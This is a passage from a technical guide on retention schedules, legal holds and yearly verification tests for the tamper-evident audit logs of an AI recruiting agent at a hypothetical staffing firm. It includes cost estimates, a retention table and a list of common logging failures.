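|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Almost none | €2,800 |
| 18 months | €500 | €1,000 |
| 26 months | €2,700 | Almost none |

With 18 months, neither error is very expensive. The firm still has to document why it exceeds the CNIL's usual maximum of a year.

**Decision records.** Court claims matter more than discovery lag here, so f(t) becomes the chance that a claim arrives in a given month. Suppose a year's decisions lead to two claims, spread evenly over five years, and the record saves the firm €20,000 on each. The expected benefit is €667 a month, far more than a holding cost of, say, €50. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 20 chance of another claim, spread evenly over the following five years, from someone who took years to learn of the discrimination. The expected benefit in that period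 is only about €17 a month, which is less than the holding cost, so the firm should stop holding the records after five years.

**Proofs.** The rule gives 87 months, but the firm should round this up to ten years. For each year's records, the extra 33 months would cost about €43 more than they are worth, but the firm would still have the proofs if an applicant sued in the ninth year with her own copy of the rejection email.

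### The staffing firm's schedule

The renewal dates below are for records made in March 2028, whose first timestamp relies on a certificate that expires in March 2034.

| Tier and content | Period | Proof | Renewal date | Who may delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payloads: CVs, prompts, tool arguments, outputs, reasoning text and tool state | 18 months | Salted digest in the log row | None; erased in September 2029 | Automatic job, run by the data protection officer |
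| Sample: payloads of a random 1% of applications | 3 years | Salted digest in the log row | None; erased in March 2031 | Automatic job, run by the data protection officer |
| Memory: each note the agent saves, with its source | 18 months after the agent stops using the note | Salted digest in the log row | 4 September 2033, if still held | Data protection officer |
| Decisions: score, criteria, model and prompt versions, approver | 5 years | Separate salted digest | None; erased in March 2033 | Data protection officer and head of legal together |
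| Matching records: extracts from the mail gateway, database and authorization server | 18 months for emails, 5 years for status changes and approvals | Salted digests under the daily root | None; erased by March 2033 | IT department, not the agent's team |
| System: prompts, tool descriptions, software versions and test results | 5 years after the version's last use | Digests under the daily root | 4 September 2033, if still held | Heads of IT and legal together |
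| Proofs: log rows, digests, roots, timestamps, certificates, public keys and erasure entries | 10 years | Qualified timestamp and an anchor that relies only on a hash function | 4 September 2033, or earlier if an algorithm weakens | Heads of IT and legal together, after 10 years |

All tiers share the daily roots, so one renewal covers everything the firm still holds. Erasure entries last as long as the other proofs, so an auditor can still explain a missing payload in year nine.

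The sample can reveal faults that take more than 18 months to emerge, so it guards against truncated lags. The firm needs to document its reason for keeping these applications longer than the rest.

The agent's account must not be able to edit or delete records in any tier. The people who run the agent should not be able to change the deletion job either, since an investigation may concern their work. An applicant's request for erasure goes to the data protection officer, who checks for a legal hold before destroying any keys.

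### When to stop deletion

A legal hold depends on somebody recognising that an ordinary event is a reason to start one. The firm should therefore list those events in advance:

| Event | What the firm stops deleting |
|---|---|
| An applicant or her lawyer alleges unfair treatment | All applications for that vacancy, with their matching records, versions and keys |
| A bias test fails, or several people report the same fault | All applications since the last test the agent passed |
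| A regulator or equality body asks for records | Everything in the request, and whatever someone needs to read and check it |
| Someone suspects a serious incident or a break-in | Every tier, and the vendor's logs, until the firm knows how far the problem extends |
| A chain check fails, or nobody can explain a missing anchor | The affected days' records and the administrators' access logs |

One named person and a deputy should be able to start a hold without anyone's approval, because a mistaken hold is easy to lift. Each night a hold is delayed, the firm destroys the payload keys for about 2,000 applications. If an applicant whom the agent rejected on 14 March 2028 complains on 1 August 2029, the firm has 44 days before it is due to destroy her payload key.

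A hold should also have an end. The head of legal can review each one every three months and release records that nobody still needs. The automatic job then erases anything past its deletion date. Microsoft recommends keeping records for one year after an investigation closes. Keeping them for that extra year would need its own justification under the GDPR.

### The yearly test

The firm can't know whether its schedule works until someone tries to use an old record. Once a year, it should hire an outsider, such as an auditor who did not set up the system, to test the records in four steps.

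The outsider chooses the numbers of the old records to check, so that the firm can't prepare. If 5% of old records are defective, one draw has a 5% chance of finding a defective record, ten draws have a 40% chance and 60 draws have a 95% chance. A program can check 60 records in seconds. The outsider should then examine a few by hand, including one from each past year, one whose payload is about to expire and one whose payload the firm has already erased.

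**Verify them away from the firm.** The outsider takes an exported copy to a computer with no access to the firm's systems. Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, which explains the design of the toolkit's hash chain, also treats offline verification as a requirement. The outsider then works through these checks:

1. Hash the payload and salt, and compare the result with the digest in the log row.
2. Recompute the row's chain value from the row and the previous chain value.
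3. Confirm that the row's number is one higher than the last and that its time is no earlier.
4. Follow the Merkle path to the daily root and check the firm's signature on it.
5. Get the anchor directly from the outside party that holds it, and compare it with the root.
6. Check each timestamp, including any renewals.
7. Look for the same action in the matching record from another system.

Emirdag's draft contains similar checks of the payload, chain, signature and sequence. A firm could pass those after rewriting and re-signing its whole log, so the outsider also needs the anchor. If a payload has been erased, the outsider skips the payload check and confirms instead that the erasure entry has the right date. The firm should also include one altered copy in the test. If that copy passes, the checking program is faulty and the other results mean little.

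To test whether the firm can restore a key, three of the five people or institutions that hold parts of the master key combine their parts, and the firm opens one old application from a backup. It should do this on a separate machine and then create a new master key if anyone might have copied the old one. The outsider also tries to open a payload whose key the firm destroyed more than 90 days ago. This attempt should fail because the last backup of that key should have expired by now.

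To rehearse a hold, the firm creates two fictitious applications whose payloads will expire in three days. On a Friday afternoon, the outsider sends a complaint about one of them to the firm's ordinary contact address. By Tuesday, that application's payload should still exist in every system, including the vendor's, and the firm should have erased the other payload on time. The outsider notes how long the complaint took to reach someone who could stop deletion.

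The legal team then searches for the first application as it would in a real case. Microsoft's *Configure and verify compliance governance* warns that the company's legal search tool does not find agents' records unless the user names each agent as a source. A lawyer who searched only the recruiters' mailboxes could therefore miss all 50 records and report that there were none.

### Common failures and how they show

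| Failure | How it shows in the test |
|---|---|
| The log existed only in memory | There are no records from before the program last restarted |
| A data migration changed the format of dates or accented letters | The text looks right, but every digest from before the migration fails |
| The firm lost an old public key or certificate | Every signature from one period fails, while the chain still passes |
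| The firm lost a decryption key | The chain passes, but the payload will not open |
| The mail gateway deleted its log early | The agent's entry passes, but there is nothing to compare it with |
| Someone deleted a record outside the schedule | A row is missing, or a payload is gone with no erasure entry |
| The nightly anchor stopped working | The firm has a root that the outside party never received |
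| The deletion job stopped working | A payload older than 18 months still opens, with no hold to explain it |
| The hold did not reach the key store | The encrypted payload survives, but its key does not |

The first failure is easy to introduce by accident. Microsoft's tutorial for its toolkit begins by creating an audit log in memory. If a developer copies that example without adding permanent storage, the log will work while the program runs but will be lost when it stops.

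Several of these failures look like tampering. Finding 100,000 bad digests from one day may point to a migration error, while a single missing row may be more serious. Sharif requires operators to record where a chain broke and to keep both the broken chain and any recovered data. For high-risk systems, the software must alert the operator within an hour. The staffing firm should run the chain and anchor checks every night. If it ran them only once a year, a fault that began the day after one test could affect 36 million records before the next.

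The firm should assign each failure an owner and a repair date, and repeat the failed step after the fix. It should also update N and the discovery curve with the year's incidents, including any that only the three-year sample revealed. If several of those took more than 18 months to surface, the firm can present them to its data protection officer as evidence for a longer payload period.
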